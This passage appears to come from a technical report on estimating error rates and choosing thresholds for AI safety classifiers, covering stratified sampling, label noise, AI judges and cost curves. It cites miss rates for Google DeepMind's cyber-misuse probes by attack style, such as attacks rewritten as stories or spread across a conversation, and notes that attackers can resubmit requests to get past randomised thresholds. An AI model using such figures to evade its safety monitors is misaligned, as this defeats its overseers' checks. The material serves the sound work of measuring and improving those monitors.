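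Several recent works conclude that ROC analysis is poorly suited to rare classes. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls the area under the ROC curve potentially deceptive under severe imbalance, because when negatives are very numerous, even many false positives give a low false positive rate. It describes the precision–recall curve as often more informative. Ash and Hughes-Oliver object that the ROC curve and its area are insensitive to how rare active compounds are. They add that using only the left part of the area addresses the need to find active compounds early but not their rarity.

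*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the areas under both the ROC and precision–recall curves. It aims to limit the share of flags that are false, which a low false-alarm rate does not ensure. The area under the precision–recall curve rewards the best precision at each required level of recall, whereas the paper maximises recall subject to a cap on the share of flags that are false. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers faces a similar problem.

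These objections are much weaker against the ROC curve itself than against the area under it. Anyone who knows the prevalence of harmful outputs can calculate the precision at each point on the curve, and plotting the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic scale would spread out the crowded left edge. An ROC curve from a test set enriched with harmful outputs also remains valid for traffic with the same kinds of harmful and harmless output, whereas a precision–recall curve from that test set can be badly misleading.

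Astronomers face the same gap between test and use. *Gravitational Lenses in UNIONS and Euclid (GLUE) I* (2025) describes a search for galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. Its training sample had one lens for every 46 other galaxies, but only about one galaxy in 10,000 in the sky is a lens. The paper describes precision–recall curves as useful for such imbalanced data, but calls the area under the ROC curve perhaps the best single number for judging a model. A precision–recall curve drawn at the training ratio would look far better than one drawn at the sky's ratio, so it is more useful than the ROC curve only after it is recalculated for the prevalence in the sky.

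That prevalence is often uncertain. If 2 in 10,000 outputs were harmful instead of 1, the invented classifier's precision at a 0.1% false alarm rate would be 15% instead of 8%. If 1 in 20,000 were harmful, it would be 4%. An evaluator can use the same ROC curve to draw a precision–recall curve for each plausible prevalence.

Changing the plot also adds no data. The 43% precision at a false-alarm rate of 0.01% is based on only two false alarms among 20,000 harmless outputs. The exact 95% interval for that false-alarm rate runs from about 0.001% to 0.036%, so the precision could be anywhere from 17% to 86%, even if the detection rate and the prevalence were known exactly.

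## How should outputs be sampled and labelled to estimate the curve?

Enriching a test set with harmful outputs changes precision and F1 but not the true ROC curve, because the detection rate depends only on harmful outputs and the false-alarm rate only on harmless ones. The effect on F1 can be large. In *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026), a benchmark for matching company names, a classifier that labels every pair a match would have an F1 of 98.6 on a part of the test where 97.3% of the pairs match, but 18.5 on a part where 10.2% match. The benchmark therefore reports recall instead of F1 for each part.

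Enriching the sample with harmful outputs greatly reduces the labelling needed. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) show in *Needle in a Haystack* that the variance of a detection rate estimated from N randomly sampled outputs is about D(1 − D)/(Nπ), where D is the detection rate and π the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a random sample must be 10,000 times as large as a set of only harmful outputs to give the same precision.

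The curve from an enriched test set is valid for traffic only if each class in the set has the same distribution of scores as that class in traffic. This condition is hard to meet for harmful outputs, because a test set's detection rate averages over kinds of harm in the proportions its makers chose. The commercial filter that Tuzhykov tested flagged 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of bystanders' reports of ongoing harm. Bystanders' reports made up 9% of the harmful messages in the test, and the filter caught about 91% overall. If half the harmful messages on a platform were bystanders' reports and half came from perpetrators, the filter would catch about 79%. Detection also varied with the model that wrote the text. The filter caught 93.6% of harmful messages written by Claude but 19 of 28 written by Qwen, a model that Tuzhykov had kept out of the main set.

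Harmless examples can mislead in the same way. Test makers often choose difficult ones, such as a harmful message with a few words changed to make it harmless. Tuzhykov's filter flagged 5.8% of these and none of 99 unrelated everyday messages. But harmless outputs are easy to sample from traffic. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 20,000 outputs contains about two harmful ones. An evaluator who treated the whole sample as harmless would measure a false-alarm rate of about 0.109% when the true rate is 0.1%.

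### Misses that nobody reviews

Operators know most about the outputs their classifier flags, because reviewers read those. If reviewers read nothing else, every known harmful output is one that the classifier caught, and its detection rate appears to be 100%. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when a test result determines who gets the definitive examination. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

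Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan is abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 are found to have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 are found to have the disease. Among biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. Applying the disease rates among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result gives about 67 cases among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones. The corrected detection rate is 67/117, or 57%.

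The corrected rate depends heavily on the few misses found in the study. If two of the 40 patients had the disease instead of five, the corrected rate would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%.

Misses are much rarer for a safety classifier. If the invented classifier screens a million live outputs at its usual threshold, it flags about 1,090, of which 90 are harmful. It misses another 10 harmful outputs, which are among the 998,910 it doesn't flag. If reviewers read all the flagged outputs and a random 20,000 of the rest, they should expect to find 0.2 misses.

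| Misses found in 20,000 | Probability | Estimated misses in all traffic | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 50 | 64% |
| 2 | 2% | 100 | 47% |

The true detection rate is 90%, and no possible result comes close to it. If the reviewers find no misses, the exact 95% upper limit on the share of misses is 0.015%, or about 150 in the million outputs. The detection rate could then be as low as 90/240, or 38%. To show that it is at least 80%, the reviewers would have to check about 133,000 unflagged outputs without finding a miss, and the chance of that is only about one in four.

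Correcting the whole curve is no easier. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients. In these studies, 10% of patients had the disease, and 10%, mostly those with high scores, received the definitive examination. The nominal 95% intervals for the corrected area under the curve contained the true value in 77% of studies. The estimates varied about as much as they would in a study of 100 patients who had all been examined.

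### Sampling by score

Reviewers can find more of the misses by reading more outputs that score just below the threshold. The evaluator divides traffic into ranges of scores, called strata, and labels a larger share of the outputs in the higher ones. Each labelled output i then has a known probability qᵢ of selection and a weight wᵢ = 1/qᵢ, the number of outputs that it represents. With yᵢ = 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, and sᵢ for the score, the estimated rates at threshold c are

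D̂(c) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ 1{sᵢ > c} / Σ wᵢ yᵢ,

Â(c) = Σ wᵢ (1 − yᵢ) 1{sᵢ > c} / Σ wᵢ (1 − yᵢ),

where 1{sᵢ > c} is 1 if the output scores above c and 0 otherwise. Moving c traces the weighted ROC curve. The same sample also gives an estimate of prevalence, Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, which an enriched test set cannot provide.

For the invented classifier, about 20,000 labels could go to these three strata:

| Score range | Outputs | Harmful | Labelled | Weight |
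|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the operating threshold | 1,090 | 90 | All | 1 |
| From there down to a 1% false-alarm rate | 9,007 | 8 | All | 1 |
| Everything lower | 989,903 | 2 | 9,900 | 100 |

Reviewers find at least 98 of the 100 harmful outputs, whereas a simple random sample of 20,000 would contain about two. In 98% of samples, they find no harmful outputs in the bottom stratum, and the estimated detection rate is 90/98, or 92%. In most of the other samples, they find one harmful output there, which counts as 100, so the estimate drops to 90/198, or 45%.

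The usual estimate is now close to the truth, but the guarantee is no better. Even if reviewers find no harm in the 9,900 outputs they read from the bottom stratum, that stratum could still contain about 300 harmful outputs, and the detection rate could be as low as 23%. The design works because most of the missed harm scored only slightly too low. If the classifier cannot recognise some kind of harm at all, outputs with that harm score like harmless ones and fall in the bottom stratum, where reviewers read one output in a hundred. A second classifier of a different type, or reports from users, could identify some of these outputs to put in a separate stratum.

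Simulations support sampling by score when the scores are informative. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a model that finds paragraphs on chosen topics. In its simulations, taking 60 paragraphs from each tenth of the score range cut the spread of estimated recall from 3.4 to 1.4 points, but cut the spread of estimated precision only from 4.5 to 3.6 points.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest runs daily. It selects posts with probability proportional to their number of views times (score^γ + ε). The small constant ε gives every post some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for posts that could never be selected. Across three policy areas, sampling by score raised the share of violations in the sample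 by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation where about 0.5% of posts broke the rules, moving from γ = 0 to γ = 1 narrowed the interval for prevalence by 46%, and γ = 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. With γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few low-scoring posts had very large weights.

*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) reports precision and recall weighted in this way. A language model sorted 4,661 instructions that developers had written for the coding agent Claude Code into three groups: 3,791 unrelated to security, 726 security rules that no built-in control could enforce, and 144 security rules that a built-in control could enforce. Two security practitioners then labelled 60 instructions from each group without seeing the model's answers. Each labelled instruction represented 63 instructions in the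 largest group and 2.4 in the smallest.

The model recognised security rules with a weighted precision of 89% (95% interval 82 to 96%) and a weighted recall of 67% (52 to 87%). These figures imply that about six of the 60 instructions labelled in the largest group were security rules that the model had missed. If all 180 instructions had been counted equally, recall would have been about 95%.

For rules with a matching control, Yan reports a recall of 100%, without an interval, and a precision of 35%, which means about 50 correct matches. The practitioners found no missed matches among the 60 instructions from the largest group, but this is compatible with up to about 185 missed matches in the whole group.

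### Resampling that follows the design

An ordinary bootstrap treats all labelled outputs as one simple random sample, so it estimates the error wrongly when the sample is stratified. The evaluator should resample separately within each stratum, drawing as many outputs as reviewers labelled there, and recompute the weighted curve each time. For a simultaneous band, the multiplier again comes from the largest standardised gap along each resampled curve. If reviewers found no harm in a stratum, the bootstrap cannot show how much they may have missed there, a limitation that also applies to a count of zero false alarms.

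The DKW and Berk–Jones bands do not apply directly to the weighted curve, because they assume equally weighted draws from one distribution. Exact binomial limits still work for the share of harmful outputs within one stratum, and the figure of 300 above comes from such a limit.

*Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data* (Iparragirre, Lumley and Barrio, 2026) tested several bootstraps on samples drawn in two stages, first clusters of people within each of five strata and then people within those clusters. The ordinary bootstrap gave intervals for the area under the curve that were too narrow. Its coverage fell further when the sample was doubled by adding people but no clusters, because it treated the extra people as independent. Resampling whole clusters also gave intervals that were too narrow when a stratum had only two clusters. The version that worked draws one cluster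 fewer than each stratum contains and multiplies the weights by a/(a − 1), where a is the number of clusters in the stratum.

### Many variants of one prompt

Safety test sets contain clusters too. A red team may try one attack in fifty wordings, and synthetic data sets expand a few ideas into many examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for prompts, reports about 1.26 million training and test records built from 2,940 subcategories of harmful and harmless content. It keeps connected records in the same split to keep variants of training examples out of the test set. This does not make the test records independent of each other.

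If n outputs come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's successes on two outputs from the same group, they carry about as much information as

n / {1 + (m − 1)ρ}

independent outputs. Suppose the 200 harmful outputs in the invented test set are ten variants each of 20 prompts, with ρ = 0.5. They are then worth about 36 independent outputs, and the 95% margin on a detection rate of 90% grows from about 4 points to about 10.

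The remedy is to resample whole groups. In *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023) simulated six blood tests on each of 100 animals. When differences between animals explained about 45% of the variation in results, nominal 95% intervals from the ordinary bootstrap contained the true area under the curve 74 to 82% of the time. When these differences explained 98%, coverage was 55 to 65%. Resampling whole animals gave about 94% coverage in every setting. These results are for the area, but a band built from ordinary resamples would understate the error for the same reason.

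If a group contains both classes, such as a harmful and a harmless answer to the same prompt, the evaluator should resample them together. The classes are then no longer independent samples, so the variance formula that adds their separate errors does not hold. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a group, such as a prompt, an attack method or a user. If variants of one attack method tend to succeed or fail together, grouping by prompt makes the band too narrow. Grouping by method is safer, but it may leave too few groups for a reliable bootstrap.

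### What a few wrong labels do

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the curve's left edge depends on the labels of about 20 outputs. The effect of 20 wrong labels, equal to 0.1% of the harmless class, depends on which outputs they fall on:

| Labelling error | Measured false-alarm rate | Measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 90% |
| 20 of the 20,000 outputs labelled harmless are harmful | 0.19% | 90% |
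| 20 random harmless outputs are labelled harmful | 0.10% | 82% |
| The 20 harmless outputs that the classifier flags are labelled harmful | 0% | 91% |

In the second row, the classifier correctly flags about 18 of the 20 hidden harmful outputs, and each counts as a false alarm. An evaluator who raised the threshold until the measured false-alarm rate was 0.1% again would get a true rate of about 0.02% and, on the normal-score curve, a detection rate of about 80%, which would make the classifier look ten points worse than it is. In the last row, the labeller makes the same mistakes as the classifier, so all the false alarms disappear from the count.

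Fraud data show the second row's problem on a larger scale. Tittelfitz (2023), in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise*, studied accounts at Amazon's cloud business, some of which the company recognised as fraudulent only later. At a threshold where the actual false-alarm rate was 1%, the early labels gave an estimate of 2.9%. Using the classifier's own scores to relabel the highest-scoring accounts as fraud lowered the estimate to zero. The harmless accounts that this method wrongly relabels have high scores, so each mistake removes a false alarm from the count. Tittelfitz proves that no other method that relabels the right number of accounts and makes the same number of mistakes understates the false-alarm rate more.

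Wrong labels distort the estimate even more in a weighted sample of traffic. Suppose reviewers mark 0.1% of harmless outputs as harmful, whatever the score. In the three-stratum design, they would wrongly label about 10 outputs in the bottom stratum as harmful, and each would count as 100 outputs. The estimate would then include about 1,000 nonexistent harmful outputs, and the detection rate would appear to be about 8%. The evaluator can have experts recheck every output labelled harmful in that stratum, since there are only about ten.

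### How far annotators and AI judges disagree

Studies that compare AI judges with people find that the two disagree on far more than one label in a thousand. These studies often report Cohen's κ, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Study | What the labels concern | Agreement of AI judge and humans | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuzhykov | Synthetic messages, after review | 96.7% | 0.94 |
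| *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) | Whether a response violates a stated rule | 86.7% | 0.71 |
| *Chain of Risk* (2026) | Unsafe final responses | 86.7% (exact severity grade) | 0.74 (safe or unsafe) |
| *MHSafeEval* (2026) | Harm in counselling dialogues | 78 to 87% | 0.33 to 0.39 |

People also disagree with each other. In *Chain of Risk*, the AI judges agreed with the human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed among themselves. Dobi and colleagues found that, measured against expert labels, a majority vote of three human reviewers had an F1 about 3 points higher than a single reviewer's. The false-positive rates of individual AI models ranged from 2.7 points below the single reviewer's to 4.5 points above it.

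These percentages come from samples with many harmful or borderline cases, so they don't measure how often a judge would err on ordinary harmless traffic. That rate is probably much lower, but to show that it is below 0.01%, the judge would have to make no errors on about 30,000 harmless outputs checked by humans. The judge's errors may also be systematic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) cites research in which apologetic or verbose phrasing affected AI judges' safety verdicts. If the same phrasing affects the classifier, the judge and the classifier will make some of the same mistakes, and the measured curve will look too good.

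### Corrections and their limits

If label errors are unrelated to the scores, simple algebra can undo them. Let a be the share of outputs labelled harmless that are really harmful, and b the share of those labelled harmful that are really harmless. The measured rates Ã and D̃ are mixtures of the true ones:

Ã = (1 − a)A + aD and D̃ = (1 − b)D + bA.

Solving for the true rates gives

A = {(1 − b)Ã − aD̃} / (1 − a − b) and D = {(1 − a)D̃ − bÃ} / (1 − a − b).

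*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) makes this kind of correction to the curve of a classifier of nuclear particles. Many of the classifier's apparent errors were correct classifications of mislabelled particles.

At very low false-alarm rates, the evaluator needs a very precise estimate of a. In the second row of the table of wrong labels, Ã is 0.19%, D̃ is 90% and a is 0.1%, so the formula recovers a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Suppose experts recheck 5,000 random outputs labelled harmless to estimate a, and find five that are harmful. The exact 95% interval for a then runs from 0.03% to 0.23%, so the corrected false-alarm rate could be anything from zero to 0.16%.

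It is better, and less work, to recheck the 38 flagged outputs in that row that are labelled harmless. This directly removes the 18 harmful outputs mislabelled as harmless from the false alarms. The evaluator should not add those 18 to the harmful class, because the two mislabelled outputs that the classifier missed would remain in the harmless class, and verification bias would return. To correct the curve over a range of thresholds, experts must recheck every output labelled harmless that scores above the lowest threshold in that range.

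Reviewers should not know which outputs they are rechecking or why. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers relabelled 84 responses on which an automated evaluator and a human had disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and changed 18 of the human labels. Rechecking only disagreements can only lower the evaluator's measured error rates, since nobody rechecks responses that both the evaluator and the human got wrong. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model, has the same weakness. It reviews the guard's apparent errors and infers that the guard's true false-positive rate is lower than the benchmarks indicate.

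For AI judges, researchers often use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If the judge calls a share p of outputs harmful, the estimated prevalence is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where q₁ is the share of harmful outputs that the judge labels correctly and q₀ the same share for harmless ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a weak judge. Rarity causes trouble even with a good judge. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, notes that at a prevalence near 1 in 1,000 the corrected count is meaningless unless q₀ is almost exactly 1. Harm in the running example is ten times rarer. And a judge that flags nothing gives the formula nothing to correct, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out.

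The correction also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates in the sample used to measure q₀ and q₁ as in the data to be corrected. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure their judge's errors on a subsample drawn with the same selection probabilities as the main sample. Prediction-powered inference, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also examines, does not model these error rates. It adjusts the average human label in a small sample by a multiple of the difference between the judge's average labels in the large and small samples. But a random human-labelled sample of 5,000 outputs would contain only 0.5 harmful outputs on average, so this method also needs sampling by score.

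The interval must include the uncertainty in whichever correction the evaluator applies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this by resampling whole papers and drawing new values of q₀ and q₁ in every bootstrap repetition. No such procedure covers disagreement about what counts as harmful. In Yan's study, the estimated share of security rules with a matching control was 14.3% when one annotator applied a loose definition of a match and 4.4% under the strict definition. The strict estimate's 95% interval was 2.6% to 6.7%, which excludes the loose estimate.

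## How do rarity and unequal costs decide the best threshold?

Whether lowering a classifier's threshold is worthwhile depends on how common harm is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Let c_miss be the extra cost of missing a harmful output instead of catching it, and c_alarm the extra cost of flagging a harmless output instead of passing it. With prevalence π, the expected cost per output is

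π · c_miss · (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) · c_alarm · FPR.

Suppose the operator lowers the threshold slightly, so that the false-alarm rate rises by a small amount h. If the ROC curve has slope r at that point, the detection rate rises by r·h. The change adds (1 − π) · c_alarm · h in false alarms and saves π · c_miss · r · h in misses. It pays for itself as long as r is greater than

S = (1 − π) · c_alarm / (π · c_miss).

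On a smooth curve that steadily flattens, the point with the lowest expected cost is where the slope equals S. Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* describes this geometrically. All points on a line of slope S have the same expected cost, and higher lines have lower expected cost, so the best threshold is where the highest such line touches the curve. In their example, negatives outnumber positives five to one. S is 5 if both errors cost the same, but 1/5 if a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm.

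An estimated ROC curve has dents, and a point inside a dent never has the lowest expected cost, however the errors are weighted. Provost and Fawcett therefore consider only points on the convex hull, the shape a string would take if stretched over the top of the curve. An operator could reach points on the hull's straight segments by choosing at random between two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues point out that minimising expected error never requires random choice, and that attackers can exploit it by resubmitting a request until it passes.

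### A miss that costs 1,000 false alarms

If 1 output in 10,000 is harmful and a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, S is 0.9999/(0.0001 × 1,000), or about 10. On the normal-score curve for the invented classifier, the slope is 10 at the threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of 0.33% and a detection rate of 95%. Only about 3% of the outputs flagged at this threshold are harmful, but any other threshold has a higher expected cost. An output that scores exactly at the threshold has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, so flagging it and passing it have the same expected cost.

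The table gives the expected cost per million outputs at the four test-set thresholds used earlier, with one false alarm as the unit of cost.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Miss costs 100 | Miss costs 1,000 | Miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 82.5% | 2,050 | 17,800 | 175,300 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,000 | 11,000 | 101,000 |
| 0.3% | 95% | 3,500 | 8,000 | 53,000 |
| 1% | 98% | 10,200 | 12,000 | 30,000 |
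| Flag nothing | 0% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The best threshold moves from a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to 0.3% and then 1% as misses become worse relative to false alarms. If a miss is only as bad as 100 false alarms, the 1% threshold is slightly worse than having no classifier.

When harm is rare, doubling its prevalence has almost the same effect on the best threshold as doubling the cost of a miss. The slope is also 10 when prevalence is 5% and a miss costs about twice as much as a false alarm. *Safety-Flag* (2026) uses the same cost formula to compare language models as content moderators. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest cost under most conditions, OLMo-2-7B when at most 5% of content was harmful, and Gemma-2-9B only when harm was both common and costly to miss.

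A threshold rule implies relative costs for misses and false alarms even when it doesn't state them. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) selects what it calls the optimal threshold for its guardrail classifiers with the Youden index, which maximises the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This threshold is the point where the ROC curve has slope 1. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, it minimises expected cost only if a miss costs 9,999 times as much as a false alarm. On the invented classifier's normal-score curve, it gives a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, or about 14,000 false alarms per million outputs. The paper also gives a "pessimistic" threshold, set at the lowest score of any known harmful example. This accepts any number of false alarms to avoid a miss in the sample, as if a miss had unlimited cost.

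### Google DeepMind's weights

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose thresholds for their probes, which detect cyber misuse in prompts to Gemini, by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on "hard negatives", which are harmless security requests that resemble attacks. The team wanted almost never to flag ordinary prompts, but would accept an occasional flag on a hard negative.

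DeepMind's weights of 50 for false alarms and 5 for misses apply to rates, not individual errors, and the two rates have very different denominators. In a million prompts with 100 attacks, one percentage point of false alarms is about 10,000 prompts, while one percentage point of misses is a single attack. The weights give a slope of 10, so at this prevalence of 1 in 10,000 they imply that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. They would make a false alarm the worse error only if more than one prompt in eleven were an attack.

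DeepMind first gave misses a weight of 1, which implies a cost ratio of about 200 at the same prevalence. The team raised the weight to 5 after seeing very high miss rates. The table shows test results for the probe the team selected for further experiments.

| Error | Weight on misses 5 | Weight on misses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms: short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| False alarms: very long ordinary coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.4% |
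| False alarms: short harmless security requests | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| False alarms: harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Misses: short attacks | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Misses: attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Misses: attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Misses: attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Misses: attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories | 42.5% | 69.6% |

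Reducing the weight from 5 to 1 cut false alarms by a factor of three or more and raised misses on every kind of attack. The two columns may not lie on the same ROC curve, because the team also used the weighted error to pick the best of 100 training runs.

The better column depends on the attacks as well as the costs. In a million ordinary prompts, the higher weight produces about 4,900 more false alarms. If the traffic also contains 100 short attacks, the higher weight catches about eight more of them, so it is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than about 600 times as much as a false alarm. If all 100 attacks are rewritten as stories, it catches about 27 more, and the break-even ratio falls to about 180.

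According to DeepMind's list of data sets, the team set thresholds using only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the weight of 2 on hard negatives affected the final test score but not the choice of threshold. Even for one kind of misuse, the team did not settle on a single set of costs. During an earlier automated search for probe designs, it used different weights, including 200 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 4 for misses, and minimised the largest weighted error instead of the average.

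### When a band cannot separate two thresholds

A simultaneous band for the ROC curve becomes a band for expected cost by simple substitution. If the true detection rate lies between L(t) and U(t) at every false-alarm rate t, then the expected cost at every t lies between

Let π be the fraction of outputs that are harmful, c_alarm the cost of a false alarm, and c_miss the cost of a missed harmful output. If the true positive rate at false positive rate t lies between the band's limits L(t) and U(t), the expected cost per output lies between (1 − π) · c_alarm · t + π · c_miss · {1 − U(t)} and (1 − π) · c_alarm · t + π · c_miss · {1 − L(t)}.

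At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the Berk–Jones band for the invented classifier runs from 72% to 98% detection. If one miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, the expected cost per million outputs is between 3,000 and 29,000, measured in false alarms. The DKW band runs from 0% to 100% detection, which puts the expected cost between 1,000 and 101,000. That range is too wide to show that the classifier is better than flagging nothing.

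An operator sets a threshold, not a false-alarm rate, so both error rates are uncertain. The exact limits for the four thresholds, which hold together with at least 95% confidence, give these costs when a miss costs 1,000:

| Estimated false-alarm rate | Estimated cost | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 17,800 | 10,900 | 26,800 |
| 0.1% | 11,000 | 5,600 | 19,000 |
| 0.3% | 8,000 | 3,800 | 15,000 |
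| 1% | 12,000 | 8,500 | 18,600 |

The smallest upper limit is 15,000, and all four lower limits are below it, so these limits alone cannot rule out any of the thresholds as the one with the lowest cost.

However, overlapping intervals are weak evidence that two costs are equal. Drummond and Holte (2005) explain in *Cost Curves* that judging a difference by whether the intervals overlap amounts to assuming the worst possible correlation between the two estimates. The estimated costs of two thresholds on the same classifier tend to rise and fall together, and only the outputs that score between the thresholds affect the difference.

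Let p be the share of harmful outputs that score between the two thresholds, and q the same share of harmless ones. Using the lower threshold saves π · c_miss · p − (1 − π) · c_alarm · q per output, and the variance of the estimated saving is

(π · c_miss)² · p(1 − p)/n_pos + {(1 − π) · c_alarm}² · q(1 − q)/n_neg.

This formula is a special case of one that *Pointwise Exact Bootstrap Distributions of Cost Curves* (Dugas and Gadoury, 2008) derives for two classifiers tested on the same data. It gives the following savings per million outputs for the invented test set.

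| Change in false-alarm rate | Extra harmful outputs caught in test | Extra harmless outputs flagged in test | Saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% to 0.1% | 15 | 14 | 6,800 | 3,100 to 10,500 |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 10 | 40 | 3,000 | −100 to 6,100 |
| 0.3% to 1% | 6 | 140 | −4,000 | −6,600 to −1,400 |

The evidence now favours the two middle thresholds over their outer neighbours, even after a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons, but it does not quite show which of the middle two is better. Treating their costs as independent would have widened the interval for the difference between them from about ±3,100 to ±5,200. These intervals rely on large-sample approximations, so they are rough when a difference depends on as few as six harmful outputs.

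Dugas and Gadoury tested such intervals on normally distributed scores, mostly with 1,000 cases in each class. Coverage was close to the nominal 90% over a wide range of costs, but it fell sharply when one class dominated the expected cost. The best threshold then often lay beyond all the observed scores, where the estimated variance is zero. Because harm is so rare, a safety operator who treats misses as only slightly worse than false alarms would be close to this situation.

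None of these intervals accounts for uncertainty about prevalence. Dugas and Gadoury offer a version that does, but it assumes that the test set's class proportions come from random sampling of deployment data. An enriched test set violates that assumption, so the evaluator should instead recalculate the costs for several plausible prevalences.

Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Decision curve analysis* that someone who has to act now should take the option with the best expected result, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Their example is a statistician choosing between two buses to catch a train. One has got passengers there on time in 70% of cases and the other in 67%. The difference could easily be chance, but the first bus is still the better choice. By this argument, the operator should use the threshold with 0.3% false alarms. Keeping a stricter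 threshold until the evidence is significant would also be a decision, probably with a worse expected result.

Vickers and colleagues say uncertainty matters when deciding whether to collect more data. They suggest calculating the probability that the chosen option is really the best, or the value of further information. If every possible difference in cost between the 0.3% and 0.1% thresholds is equally plausible before seeing the data, there is about a 97% chance that the 0.3% threshold has the lower cost. Knowing for certain which has the lower cost would save, on average, only the equivalent of about 17 false alarms per million outputs. To have an 80% chance of getting a 95% interval that excludes zero, an evaluator would need about 450 harmful outputs instead of 200. A small operator might reasonably decide not to label the extra outputs just to choose between these thresholds.

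### Cost curves and net benefit

A single cost table is of little use to a reader who disagrees with its costs. Drummond and Holte designed cost curves for this situation. The horizontal axis combines prevalence and costs into one number,

x = π · c_miss / {π · c_miss + (1 − π) · c_alarm},

which equals 1/(1 + S). The vertical axis shows the expected cost as a share of what a classifier that got everything wrong would incur. Each threshold is then a straight line that starts at its false-alarm rate on the left, where only false alarms matter, and ends at its miss rate on the right, where only misses matter. The lowest line at any x is the cheapest threshold there, and the line segments that are lowest somewhere correspond to the corners of the ROC curve's convex hull.

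For the invented classifier at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the places where these lines cross give the best of the four thresholds for each reader:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best of the four thresholds |
|---|---|
| About 4 to 93 | 0.03% false alarms |
| 93 to 400 | 0.1% |
| 400 to 2,300 | 0.3% |
| 2,300 to about 500,000 | 1% |

Below this range, flagging nothing has a lower cost than using any of the four thresholds, and above it, flagging everything has a lower cost. These limits are easy to overlook on an ROC curve. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced a published comparison of training methods on sonar data. The comparison had included cost ratios of 5:1 and 10:1, and at those ratios every classifier in their reproduction was worse than putting all cases in the same class.

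Net benefit expresses the same comparison in a unit that may be easier to understand. It is the share of outputs that are harmful and caught, minus a penalty for false alarms:

net benefit = π · TPR − (c_alarm/c_miss) · (1 − π) · FPR.

The threshold with 0.3% false alarms catches 95 harmful outputs per million and raises 3,000 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, those false alarms cancel out three catches. The net benefit is therefore 92 per million, the same as catching 92 harmful outputs with no false alarms. The other thresholds have net benefits of about 82, 89 and 88, from the strictest to the laxest, and flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero.

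Medical researchers plot net benefit against the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would treat, and call the result a decision curve. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that, at any given threshold, the same model is best on the decision curve and on a closely related cost curve. But they warn against comparing or averaging net benefit across thresholds without further assumptions, because the meaning of its scale changes with the costs.

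A standard decision curve also treats the classifier's scores as accurate probabilities. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the operator should flag any output with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. But harmful outputs are about a hundred times as common in the invented test set as in traffic. If the scores are accurate probabilities for the test set, the threshold should be about 9%. Using 0.1% instead would flag nearly 5% of harmless outputs on the normal-score curve. The net benefit calculation must also use the prevalence in traffic. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* makes this correction for medical studies enriched with positive cases.

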